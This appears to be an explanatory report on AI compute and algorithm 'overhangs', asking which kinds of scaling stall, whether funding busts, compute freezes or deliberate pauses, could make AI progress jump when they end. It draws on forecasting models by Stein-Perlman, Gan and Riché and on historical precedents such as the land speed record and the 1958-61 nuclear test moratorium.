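# Which kinds of AI scaling stall make later progress abrupt

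## What is an overhang, and what makes progress abrupt?

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on computing power, algorithms, data, money and the work of researchers, which have all grown together for more than a decade. If one of these stopped growing, AI could stall while the others kept accumulating. The unused stock of chips or ideas, which writers on AI call an *overhang*, might then make progress very fast once the stall ended. This matters for policy because rapid progress after a government-imposed pause could cancel the delay the pause was meant to create. An overhang could also build up during a stall that nobody chooses, such as one caused by a collapse in funding.

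A *stall* is a period of a year or more in which the capability of the best AI systems stops rising or rises far more slowly than before. The stalls discussed below are hypothetical, because no general stall was under way in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous high was 169, and the new score was above the recent trend.

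### The inputs

*Compute* is the computing power that goes into AI, and people count it in chips or arithmetic operations. Developers use it for *training*, which makes a model from data, and *inference*, which runs the finished model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the two main stages of training. Pretraining produces a raw model that is good at compressing text, and so in effect at predicting it. Reinforcement learning then teaches that model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant.

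Money buys chips, data and researchers' time. *Price-performance*, the amount of compute that a given sum buys, rises as chips improve, so even a flat budget yields more compute over time. Researchers supply *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. The name is a little misleading, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better data as algorithmic progress, and suggests that better data may account for most of the measured gain.

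*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, its researchers can reach the same capability with 50 units, so its algorithms are twice as efficient, and the lab has bought enough chips to train with 300 units. Its effective compute is now 2 × 300 = 600 units, six times the original. Better algorithms alone would have doubled effective compute and new chips alone would have tripled it, so a stall in one input need not stop the other from accumulating.

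The growth rate of the algorithmic factor is uncertain, even though some estimates are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three of these. Epoch AI once found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold. But Epoch AI reports that published estimates, with their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

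The multiplication also assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every size of training run, and some do not. One experiment that Epoch AI describes compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Those runs are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures are only a rough guide. But if the pattern holds, some of the apparent stock of better algorithms would help much less without more compute.

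### Several meanings of one word

The term "hardware overhang" owes much of its currency to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wanted to know how quickly a machine of roughly human ability would move beyond it, and framed the answer as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang lowers recalcitrance. If plenty of chips already exist, for example, a new system can become more capable just by running on more of them. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes and comments from an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also discusses a "content overhang", in which a machine that reads very fast gains a great deal from its first encounter with the internet. Bostrom also suggests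 that a single missing insight could hold back an otherwise complete system, but that case belongs with stalls that wait for a new method. *Superintelligence 27*, the same group's notes on a later chapter, concludes that the more hardware improves before machine intelligence arrives, the larger the overhang and the faster the explosion that follows.

Participants in the reading group reasonably objected that a machine that reads so fast would have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and that if hardware was cheap and useful, its builders would already have been using a lot of it. Developers tend to use up easy sources of improvement as they go, so little should remain at the critical moment. The objectors look right about content, since developers now train language models on vast amounts of web text from the start. But the objection assumes that developers are free to use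 whatever is available. During a stall they may not be, so the case for an overhang is stronger there than in Bostrom's original setting.

Later writers have used the word for different things. *Hardware overhang*, published in 2018 by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, stays close to Bostrom's definition. It uses the term for a situation in which there is enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software. Once one such system exists, many probably do. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems remain rare for a time.

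Zach Stein-Perlman proposed a different meaning in *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023). He defines overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable, mainly by training with more compute, if they wanted to and were free to. The natural unit is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. If a lab's largest training run used 10<sup>26</sup> operations and it could promptly carry out a useful run of 10<sup>28</sup>, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

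The 2018 definition concerns inference and the 2023 one concerns training, so an overhang can be large by one definition and small by the other. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay guesses that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but runs on about eight. The commenter also points out that the gap widens as models grow, since a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. The larger model needs more training data as well as more arithmetic for each piece of it. A lab that already trains on every chip it can get therefore has almost no overhang in the 2023 sense, yet once training ends, the same chips could run many copies of the model. If chip production continued during a cap on training runs, both kinds of overhang would tend to grow, because labs would have more room to scale up training once the cap was lifted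 and more chips would be available to run the resulting models.

The meaning of "overhang" also depends on whether human-level AI exists yet. Before it does, the word can mean that somebody might find the decisive algorithm while training runs are still far smaller than the largest that money could buy, so that a quick scale-up would be enough to reach human-level AI. Afterwards, it can mean how much more intelligent the first human-level system could become on the same compute by finding better algorithms for itself. People also use the word more loosely, to claim that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. This looser sense is not very useful, because very little hardware might be enough with good enough methods, and nobody knows which methods researchers are about to find.

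From here on, *overhang* means a stock of some input to AI, such as chips or algorithms, that could quickly raise capability once an obstacle goes away. This is close to Stein-Perlman's meaning, but it includes unused algorithms as well as unused compute. The 2018 meaning matters when asking how many copies of a new system could run at once. The room for improvement after human-level AI matters if a stall ends near that level, because the first systems to appear might then speed up the recovery.

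### The kinds of stall

Different obstacles stop different inputs, and what accumulates behind each obstacle differs accordingly.

| Kind of stall | What stops | What may keep growing |
|---|---|---|
| Investment bust | Funding for AI; some chips fall idle | Price-performance; algorithms, if researchers stay in the field |
| Compute freeze | Growth in the total stock of AI compute | Algorithms and data |
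| Data shortage | The supply of useful new training data | Compute, money and algorithms |
| Missing method | Gains from current methods, until a new idea arrives | Compute, data and money |
| Deliberate pause | Usually the training of the most capable models, by law, treaty or company decision | Chips, algorithms and data |

An investment bust and a compute freeze both limit the supply of chips, but a bust leaves some existing chips idle, while in a freeze every chip may stay in use. A data shortage and a missing method can look alike from outside because in both cases labs keep buying chips but get less progress from them.

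The last column lists possibilities, because the inputs feed one another. Stein-Perlman describes several of these loops: AI products earn revenue that pays for more compute, the promise of better models attracts investors and talented staff, AI tools speed up research, and chatbot users generate data. A stall weakens all of these. A lab with no new model to sell may struggle to keep its researchers, even if they are free to continue their work. Stein-Perlman infers that a full return to the old trend is less realistic than it would be if inputs simply accumulated during a stall.

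### After the stall

One worked example lets us compare the five kinds of stall. Before the stall, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3.5-fold a year, so effective compute grows 12.25-fold (3.5 × 3.5). Price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, so spending must grow 2.5-fold to deliver the 3.5-fold growth in compute. These rates are fixed for comparison, and the real ones are uncertain, as the estimates of algorithmic progress show. The frontier then stands still for three years. If the trend had continued, effective compute would have grown about 1,840-fold (12.25<sup>3</sup>) over those years.

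Three things could happen next. Progress might resume at the old rate, in which case effective compute grows 12.25-fold in the first year and the frontier stays permanently three years behind the old trend. Progress might instead be faster than the old rate and move back towards the old trend, which is called *catch-up*. At double the old pace, or 150-fold a year, it would take three years to make up the three lost to the stall. Or progress might jump, with most of the 1,840-fold gain arriving within months. Stein-Perlman thinks the outcome would be somewhere between resuming at the old rate and returning fully to the old trend, but does not claim to know where.

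A jump requires a large stock, an obstacle that disappears suddenly, and a short *absorption time*. If the limit rises gradually, labs can use the stock gradually. Absorption time is how long it takes to turn a stored input into more capable models, and it can be long even when the chips are already available. Stein-Perlman notes that a lab would handle a run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations better if it had done one of 10<sup>27</sup> the year before.

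AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump in technological progress, which it calls a *discontinuity*, by how many years early the advance came. Suppose a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. Only five have passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

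AI Impacts examined 38 trends, picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found ten events that produced large and robust ones. Nuclear weapons, for example, put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its previous trend. None of the ten was in AI. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 contain no discontinuity of even ten years. Neither does the 2012 result of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, although there were only two earlier years of data to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that AI is more likely than other technologies to see a large discontinuity, but it treats the question as open.

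This is weaker evidence about stalls than it seems, because the measure of discontinuity is barely sensitive to them. If the frontier in the worked example jumps straight back to its old trend, the discontinuity is zero when measured from the last advance before the stall, since three years of progress took three years. Measured from the flat stretch just before the jump, the discontinuity is about three years, well short of moderate. A ten-year discontinuity at these growth rates would require effective compute to jump about 76 billion-fold. A recovery could therefore be trivial by the standards of bridges and explosives and still deliver three years of AI progress in a few months, which would be abrupt for anyone who had to respond to it.

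Such people stand to lose *warning time*, the time between the first clear sign of a dangerous capability and its arrival. Suppose the first sign appears in a model with a tenth of the effective compute that the full capability requires. On the old trend, they have about eleven months to react. If three years of progress fit into six months, they have less than two. If a lab covers the whole distance in a single training run, the first model to show the sign already has the capability.

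## What decides whether progress jumps when a stall ends?

Progress jumps after a stall only if a large stock of unused inputs has built up, the obstacle ends suddenly, and developers can put the stock to use quickly. The size of the jump also depends on how much each step of progress relies on the one before. Even a million spare chips would produce no jump if a regulator released them a few thousand at a time, or if nobody could manage a training run of that size without practicing on smaller ones.

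### Resuming the old rate or returning to the curve

In an essay on overhang for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman contrasts two simplified models. In the resume model, progress continues at the old rate after the pause. In the return model, the level labs could achieve keeps rising during the pause, and labs catch up to it once they are free to. A leading lab that pauses alone loses its lead permanently under the resume model but only temporarily under the return model.

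Which model is closer to the truth depends on how much progress compute can produce by itself. Stein-Perlman asks how good a model someone could have trained in 2018 with as much compute as OpenAI later used for GPT-4. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute accounts for most of the progress, and a lab with enough spare chips could return to the curve in a single training run. If it would have been much weaker, the lab would also need the methods researchers developed in between. A similar question is how efficiently labs can turn extra money into compute, and compute into capability. They may waste little, or they may waste almost all the money they spend on runs far larger than any before. Here too, Stein-Perlman expects something in between.

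A stall weakens the feedback loops between AI progress and its inputs, which slows the rise of the underlying curve and makes a full return less likely. One loop has the opposite effect, because alarming new capabilities can provoke public hostility and regulation, and a stall postpones them. Stein-Perlman thinks the loops speed up progress on balance, which is plausible but gives only the direction of the effect. Estimating its size requires an explicit model of how research depends on compute.

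### A pause in which only compute grows

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates exactly how far a lab catches up after one kind of pause. Gan is an economist, and the paper is mainly about whether a regulator can limit the danger from AI without delaying it too long. The calculation covers a future period that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as a scenario assumption, not an estimate.

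Gan measures capability by an index F that runs from 0 to 1 over the period. It rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)<sup>ε</sup>

where K is the lab's compute, x is the share of it that goes to making models more capable, and ε is how strongly research speed responds to compute. The factor φ(F) stands for the help that AI gives to AI research, which grows as models improve. In the scenario ε is one half, so research speed rises with the square root of compute, and a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months. Leaving aside the help from better models, research speed therefore doubles every twelve.

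Dividing both sides by φ(F) shows that each stretch of capability takes a fixed amount of research, whenever the lab does it. Set the speed of research at the start to 1. By month t it is 2<sup>t/12</sup>, and the total research done by then is proportional to 2<sup>t/12</sup> − 1, the area under that curve. Now suppose the lab stops at month z for δ months while its compute keeps growing. It misses the research it would have done between month z and month z + δ, and has to make up that amount before it reaches any later milestone. If the lab would have reached a milestone in month t without the pause, it now does so in month T, where

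2<sup>T/12</sup> = 2<sup>t/12</sup> + C, and C = 2<sup>z/12</sup> × (2<sup>δ/12</sup> − 1)

C is the missed research. For a 12-month pause at the very start, z is 0, δ is 12 and C is 1, which gives these dates:

| Milestone date without a pause | Date after a 12-month pause | Delay in months | Speed relative to no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Month 6 | Month 15.3 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
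| Month 12 | Month 19.0 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Month 18 | Month 23.2 | 5.2 | 1.35 |

The lab finishes at about month 23.2 instead of 18, so it regains 6.8 of the 12 months it lost. When it resumes, it moves twice as fast as it would have at the same level of capability without the stall, because a year's growth in compute has doubled its research speed. This advantage shrinks as the lab catches up, because by the end it is only 5.2 months late and has only 5.2 months' worth of extra compute.

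Both of Stein-Perlman's models are limiting cases of this equation. With no compute growth, every milestone arrives 12 months late, as in the resume model. With compute growth and enough work remaining, the delay approaches zero, as in the return model. Between these limits, the delay depends heavily on the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If it rose in direct proportion to compute, the same pause would delay the end by only 2.8 months. If it rose with the fourth root, the delay would be 7.6 months.

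Longer pauses make the recovery much sharper. After a 36-month pause, research would be eight times as fast when it resumed, and the lab would get through the 18-month period in 3.6 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a weaker effect for a country that is six months behind a leader. If the leader halted, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. If both countries paused for 24 months while their compute grew, a follower that then broke the agreement would need only 5.74 months. Its own research would be four times as fast by then, but its catch-up time would only about halve, because at first it would make most of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, and extra chips do not speed that up.

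Gan's equation assumes that capability research stops during the pause, so no better algorithms accumulate. This makes the recovery look too slow for any stall in which researchers keep working. The equation also assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab does, although a lab with nothing new to sell might have to cut its chip orders, and that the lab puts all its new chips to work on the day the pause ends. Both of these assumptions make the recovery look too fast.

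An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show how large an effect stored algorithms could have. Capability equals the quality of algorithms, A, times training compute, T, until A reaches T. Beyond that point, better algorithms add nothing and capability stays at T². Suppose T stays at 100 while researchers improve A from 50 to 400. Capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000, then stops rising. If T later rises to 400, capability jumps to 160,000, a 16-fold gain from four times the compute. Real algorithms may not behave this neatly, but the example shows that a large stock of methods can exist without showing up in the performance of current models.

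### Whether labs can skip steps

In Gan's scenario, a lab has to pass every capability milestone in order. More compute speeds up its research, so its progress accelerates but never jumps. The idea of effective compute suggests that progress could be more abrupt. A lab that suddenly had a hundred times as many chips could go straight to a training run a hundred times as large, and the next model it finished would reflect the whole gain.

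Comments from people at the labs about large runs suggest smaller steps. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says that labs want experiments to confirm they have the right algorithm before they bet on a long and costly run. Epoch AI makes the same point about growth in general, saying it is useful to know how well a method responds to more compute before building far more infrastructure around it. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) expects that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, partly because labs take a while to learn how to carry out much bigger runs. If so, labs at any moment have some compute that they do not yet know how to use well.

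AI may already have been through one overhang. Epoch AI suggests that between 2010 and 2018, researchers ran experiments that were small relative to the compute available. As developers realized that deep learning improved with scale, they made their training runs larger very quickly, until runs beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> operations needed big dedicated clusters and growth slowed. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. If it is right, developers took years to use the spare compute, even though no law or shortage held them back. That looks more like a period of rapid growth than a sudden jump. Today's labs would probably be quicker, because they already know that larger training runs produce better models and have teams dedicated to scaling.

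What labs are allowed to do during the stall also affects how much step dependence slows the recovery. If they can keep running small and medium experiments, they can settle many questions about the next large run in advance. But they cannot discover problems that appear only at full size, such as hardware failures across a cluster several times larger than any they have used.

### Sudden and gradual release

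Suppose a cap on training runs holds for three years while chips accumulate at the usual rate. If the cap vanishes overnight, labs can use three years' growth in compute as soon as they are able to absorb it. If the cap rises steadily and stops mattering only after two more years, labs get five years' growth in compute over those two years, which is 2.5 times the old pace but far from a jump. A law can lapse in a day, so how a government lifts a pause matters a great deal. Funding usually returns more slowly. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for growth in steps of about tenfold, checking the returns from each step before paying for the next, because the returns are uncertain and the sums are enormous.

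Labs can also choose not to use the stock to go faster. In Gan's scenario, a lab that resumes a year late can progress at its originally planned pace, staying a year behind schedule, with one eighth of its compute on capability research instead of one half. The rest could serve customers or go to safety research. An overhang therefore determines how fast labs could go, but competition strongly affects whether they go that fast, because a lab has little reason to hold back if it expects its rivals to use their whole stock on capability.

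### Three pools that drain at different speeds

Gan considers one stored input, while Riché (2023), in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, uses three: investment, hardware efficiency (price-performance) and software efficiency (capability per unit of compute). Capability is the sum of their logarithms, so a tenfold gain in any of them counts the same. Riché treats each input as a pool of a fixed number of tenfold gains, which developers gradually use up. The "takeoff", a period of explosive progress, begins when capability reaches a fixed threshold, for example when AI can automate more than 90 percent of cognitive work, and ends when the pools are empty.

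Riché concludes that nobody can shrink all the pools at once, and calls this "no free lunch". Suppose the pools hold 4 tenfold gains from investment, 6 from hardware and 10 from software, and takeoff requires 10 in all. Developers might use 2 from investment, 3 from hardware and 5 from software, which leaves 2, 3 and 5. If a pause on software research limits them to 2 from software, they need 8 from the other pools, perhaps 3 from investment and 5 from hardware. That leaves 1, 1 and 8. The total left is 10 either way, but after the pause most of it is software.

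The mix matters because developers can use up software gains faster than they can build chips or power plants. The copies of a new model that run on its training chips can also work on better software, which strengthens this effect. In Riché's formulas, a hundredfold rise in investment lets a lab run ten times as many copies, which use up the software pool about three times as fast. When Riché assumed that developers draw on the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 tenfold gains a year with the copies included, but only from 25.5 to 28 without them.

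Those speeds are not forecasts, as Riché acknowledges. Riché chose the rate at which the pools drain so that takeoff would begin near 2040, and assumed that they drain a hundred times as fast afterwards, with adjustments for delays. The size of the effect from extra copies depends on a guess about how well identical AI researchers would work in parallel. The direction of the results is more reliable than the numbers, but it also depends on the assumption that the pools are fixed.

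One commenter on Riché's essay notes that the investment pool consists of chips that the largest training run could use but does not yet use, and that this pool doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on AI chips. A lab that scales up early therefore gives the pool less time to grow, and a lab that waits has more to scale into. The commenter is right, and for stalls this is a serious objection to the strict trade-off. The total left at the threshold can rise during a stall if factories keep making chips, and may barely change if a collapse in funding shuts them down. The model's point about speed still holds. Two stalls that leave stocks of the same total size can end very differently if one stock consists of methods that labs can apply at once and the other of money that someone still has to turn into data centers.

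### How long absorption takes

Epoch AI has estimated, for different scales of compute investment, how long it takes to go from planning a project to using the resulting model.

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
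| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Together, these figures add roughly a year for each tenfold increase in compute. They are typical values, and determined companies have beaten them. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes one to two years.

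Newer figures for the largest sites fit the table fairly well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives about 2.1 years to build a data center that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear plant. Individual projects take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The fastest project Quartz (2026) reported was xAI's Colossus 2, which had a target of 12 months. A stall can also leave half-finished buildings, which can be put to use sooner than unspent money. Epoch AI, which tracks construction by satellite, assumes it takes about 150 days after the roof is finished to fit out the interior, install and connect the chips, and begin operation. A company that paused construction after finishing the roof could therefore be running chips about five months after resuming work, if it could get them.

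A lab that already has all the chips it needs still has to train the model. Recent large runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 3, have taken up to 90 days, according to a comment from Epoch AI on *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*. Training times have since been growing by about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a natural limit of about nine months around 2027. The limit exists because a longer run does more arithmetic but, to finish by a given date, has to start sooner, with older chips and algorithms. The best length is one divided by the combined continuous rate at which chips and algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, that rate is about 1.4 a year and the best length is 8.6 months. By the same reasoning, labs should prefer shorter runs during a rapid catch-up, when each month of waiting brings a bigger improvement.

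Epoch AI notes that labs often announce a model weeks or months after training ends. So a lab that already has the chips and the methods might show the first results of a recovery within four months to a year. A lab with only money might need two to three years, by which time the level implied by the old trend would have risen further.

Absorption time does not always make a recovery smoother. If a lab puts its whole stock into one nine-month run, outsiders see no progress for nine months and then see all of it at once. A lab that takes several steps and releases a model after each spreads the same gain over a longer period.

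### The inputs to the three-year case

The worked example of a three-year stall takes its rate of compute growth from Nesov, who compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, with about 24,000 chips, to one planned for 2026 with 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips. Computing power grows about 160-fold between them, or 3.55-fold a year. Better price-performance contributes about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. The rate for algorithms, about 3.5-fold a year, matches an estimate that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker inferred from how AI agents' performance on software tasks varies with training compute (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025).

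The table uses these rates to show how far each input would fall behind its trend if it did not grow for three years. It also converts each shortfall into months of progress at the old rate, when effective compute grew 12.25-fold a year.

| Input | Fixed growth per year | Three-year shortfall | Months of old progress | Newer measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5-fold | 43-fold | 18 | 5-fold for the largest training runs; 2.6-fold for total capacity |
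| of which spending | 2.5-fold | 16-fold | 13 | 3.5-fold for training costs |
| of which price-performance | 1.4-fold | 2.7-fold | 5 | 1.49-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.5-fold | 43-fold | 18 | Estimates from 2-fold to 60-fold |

An input that keeps growing at its old rate during a stall builds up a stock equal to the stall's shortfall. If chips pile up unused at the old rate, the stock is 43-fold. If spending on chips stops and only their price-performance improves, the stock is 2.7-fold, and even an instant recovery would bring back only about five months of progress.

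The newer rates for compute differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI finds that the compute in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure. But longer runs account for 1.4-fold of that, which leaves about 3.6-fold for the chips themselves, close to the fixed rate. The world's total stock of compute has grown more slowly, by an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI, and by 2.6-fold in the latest year according to a November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights*. Leading labs' compute has been growing faster than the rest of the industry's. In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold while the world's stock tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

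The yearly gain from better algorithms is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts it at twofold to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, including improvements made after the main stage of training. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, which falls between the two ranges.

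If compute actually grows fivefold a year, algorithms improve tenfold and price-performance improves 1.49-fold, the old trend would have added a factor of 125,000 in three years instead of about 1,840. Algorithms would account for 21 of the 36 lost months and compute for 15. Price-performance alone would account for less than four. These newer rates make stored algorithms more important and cheaper chips slightly less so, but the calculations below still use the fixed rates.

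The 43-fold stock of compute allows a rough estimate of how fast a recovery could be. By Gan's equation, with compute growing 3.5-fold a year, research would be about 6.5 times as fast on resumption, and a lab would make three years' worth of progress in about 12 months. If labs can instead put the chips straight into training but will risk only a tenfold increase in run size at a time, they need two runs to use the stock. With three-month runs, they would make in six months the progress that used to take about two years. With nine-month runs, the two runs would take a year and a half, and progress would be less than twice as fast as before the stall.

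## Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for older technologies whose progress jumped after a stall and found no good examples (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, 2023).

Heninger imagined a worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban. In a true precedent, an outside cause such as a war or a law halts a technology while its most important input, such as engines for vehicles or steel for large structures, keeps improving. When the halt ends, the better input returns the technology to its old trend.

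Heninger searched the 21 case studies in AI Impacts' investigation of discontinuities and the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, a Santa Fe Institute collection that mostly tracks the cost and output of technologies over time. Heninger examined several hundred graphs from these sources, looking first for steady growth followed by a pause and then rapid growth back to the trend, and only then for the cause of the pause. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

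### The near misses

The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, rose slightly in 1947, and then stood for 16 years until Craig Breedlove averaged more than 407 miles per hour in a jet car in 1963, as Michigan Public (2024) recounts. Rivals had reached 434 by October 1964. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record's growth increased from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164. Heninger's explanation is that the Second World War diverted industry away from fast cars while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get those engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service.

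Even so, the record did not quite get back to its prewar trend, and it soon stalled again. AI Impacts finds no discontinuity of more than ten years if a single straight line covers the whole history, but four of 12 to 25 years if the history is split into several trends. The rapid growth also began 18 years after the war ended, so the end of the war did not set it off. Few people were trying to break the record, and Heninger suspects that somebody would have built a jet car sooner if the technology had mattered more. AI labs would be unlikely to leave a much better chip unused for years.

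Prohibition banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933. During those years, American industry became more efficient and producers abroad kept working, so alcohol should have been cheaper to make when the ban ended. Heninger could not find comparable cost figures for the years before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that costs had suddenly dropped. But this is weak evidence, because taxes, the Depression and changed habits also affected how much people drank.

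Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power think looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. Heninger points out that they would expect costs to fall about a million-fold if they believed in a full return to the old trend. That comparison is unfair to the overhang idea, since the trend line is based on data from only 1963 to 1966 and no reactor can cost less than its materials. Heninger concedes that the old trend would probably not have lasted. Even so, the advocates' expectations are closer to the resume model than to the return model.

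Optical fibre produced the graph that looked most like an overhang. The graph tracks the amount of data a cable can carry multiplied by the distance it can carry it, so it concerns the technology itself and not the fibre that lay unused after the dot-com crash. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three that worked together. Progress stalled until engineers had all three, then performance rose quickly to the old trend and stayed on it for at least another decade. Particle accelerators have followed a similar pattern since about 1930, improving rapidly after each new design and more slowly as engineers exhausted its potential.

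Heninger excludes both cases because the obstacle was technical, which is reasonable when studying the effects of a ban. The cases are more relevant to an AI stall caused by a missing method. Fibre shows that a full return to trend is possible after such a stall, but one or two examples cannot show how often it happens.

### Why catch-up might be rare

Heninger offers some explanations for the lack of examples, and describes them as speculative. One is that bans tend to persist. The coalition that won a temporary ban is usually still there when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has lost money and influence. Governments and scientific bodies also tend to keep part of a ban when they lift it. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different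 sources. A conference at Asilomar replaced the pause with strict guidelines the following year, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

However, most policies do not last forever. Heninger cites a preprint by Zach Freitas-Groff, which found that only about 40 percent of the policies voters narrowly approved in US state referendums were still in force after a few decades. A few decades is much longer than the three years in the worked example, so Heninger's point still applies to short pauses. But it is only a reason to doubt that a pause would end cleanly. It is not evidence about how fast progress would be if one did, or about stalls that no government imposed.

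Another explanation is that money and people leave. New technologies often depend on investors' hopes for future profits, and even a temporary ban gives investors and students a reason to look elsewhere. Heninger expects that money could return soon after a ban ended but that skilled people would come back more slowly. The same applies to an investment bust.

The input may also stop improving. Racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a halt in racing did not slow the engines' improvement. AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for some specialized ones. A collapse in AI spending would therefore slow the improvement of chips, which are AI's main input. A ban on training new frontier models would slow it less, because companies would still need chips to run existing models.

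Heninger concludes that an overhang is plausible but should not be the default expectation. If the ban ended at all, AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one.

### What the search could have missed

Heninger reports that many graphs show pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but does not count the pauses that had outside causes. Without that count, it is hard to tell how often technologies catch up after an outside halt. A single near miss among fifty such pauses would be good evidence that catch-up is rare, but one among four or five would be very weak evidence.

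Looking for catch-up in the shape of a graph makes the problem worse. A three-year stall is hard to see in a record that people break only once or twice a decade. A partial catch-up may look like ordinary noise, and if a series begins shortly before the jump, it doesn't show whether the jump returned to an earlier trend.

A different objection, from a reader's comment on Heninger's essay, is that many technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so little builds up when the researchers stop. But AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. If so, many of Heninger's graphs describe technologies that had no stock to draw on when work resumed. The objection is sound, but unless somebody kept buying chips during the stall, cheaper chips would recover only about five months of progress in the three-year case.

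### The nuclear test moratorium

In late 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union each voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons, a case Heninger does not discuss. The halt lasted until 1 September 1961, just under three years, almost exactly as long as the stall in the worked example. It began and ended for political reasons. In *An unearthly spectacle*, a history of the largest Soviet bomb, Wellerstein (2021) attributes the resumption mainly to the Berlin crisis and to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's wish to look tough in front of the new American president, John F. Kennedy.

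Weapons designers kept working during the testing moratorium. According to Time's *The Atom*, US laboratories developed some 30 weapons in that period, and their scientists were anxious to test them fully. In this respect the moratorium resembled a ban on large training runs that leaves other AI research alone. The annual counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* show how quickly testing recovered.

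| Year | US tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

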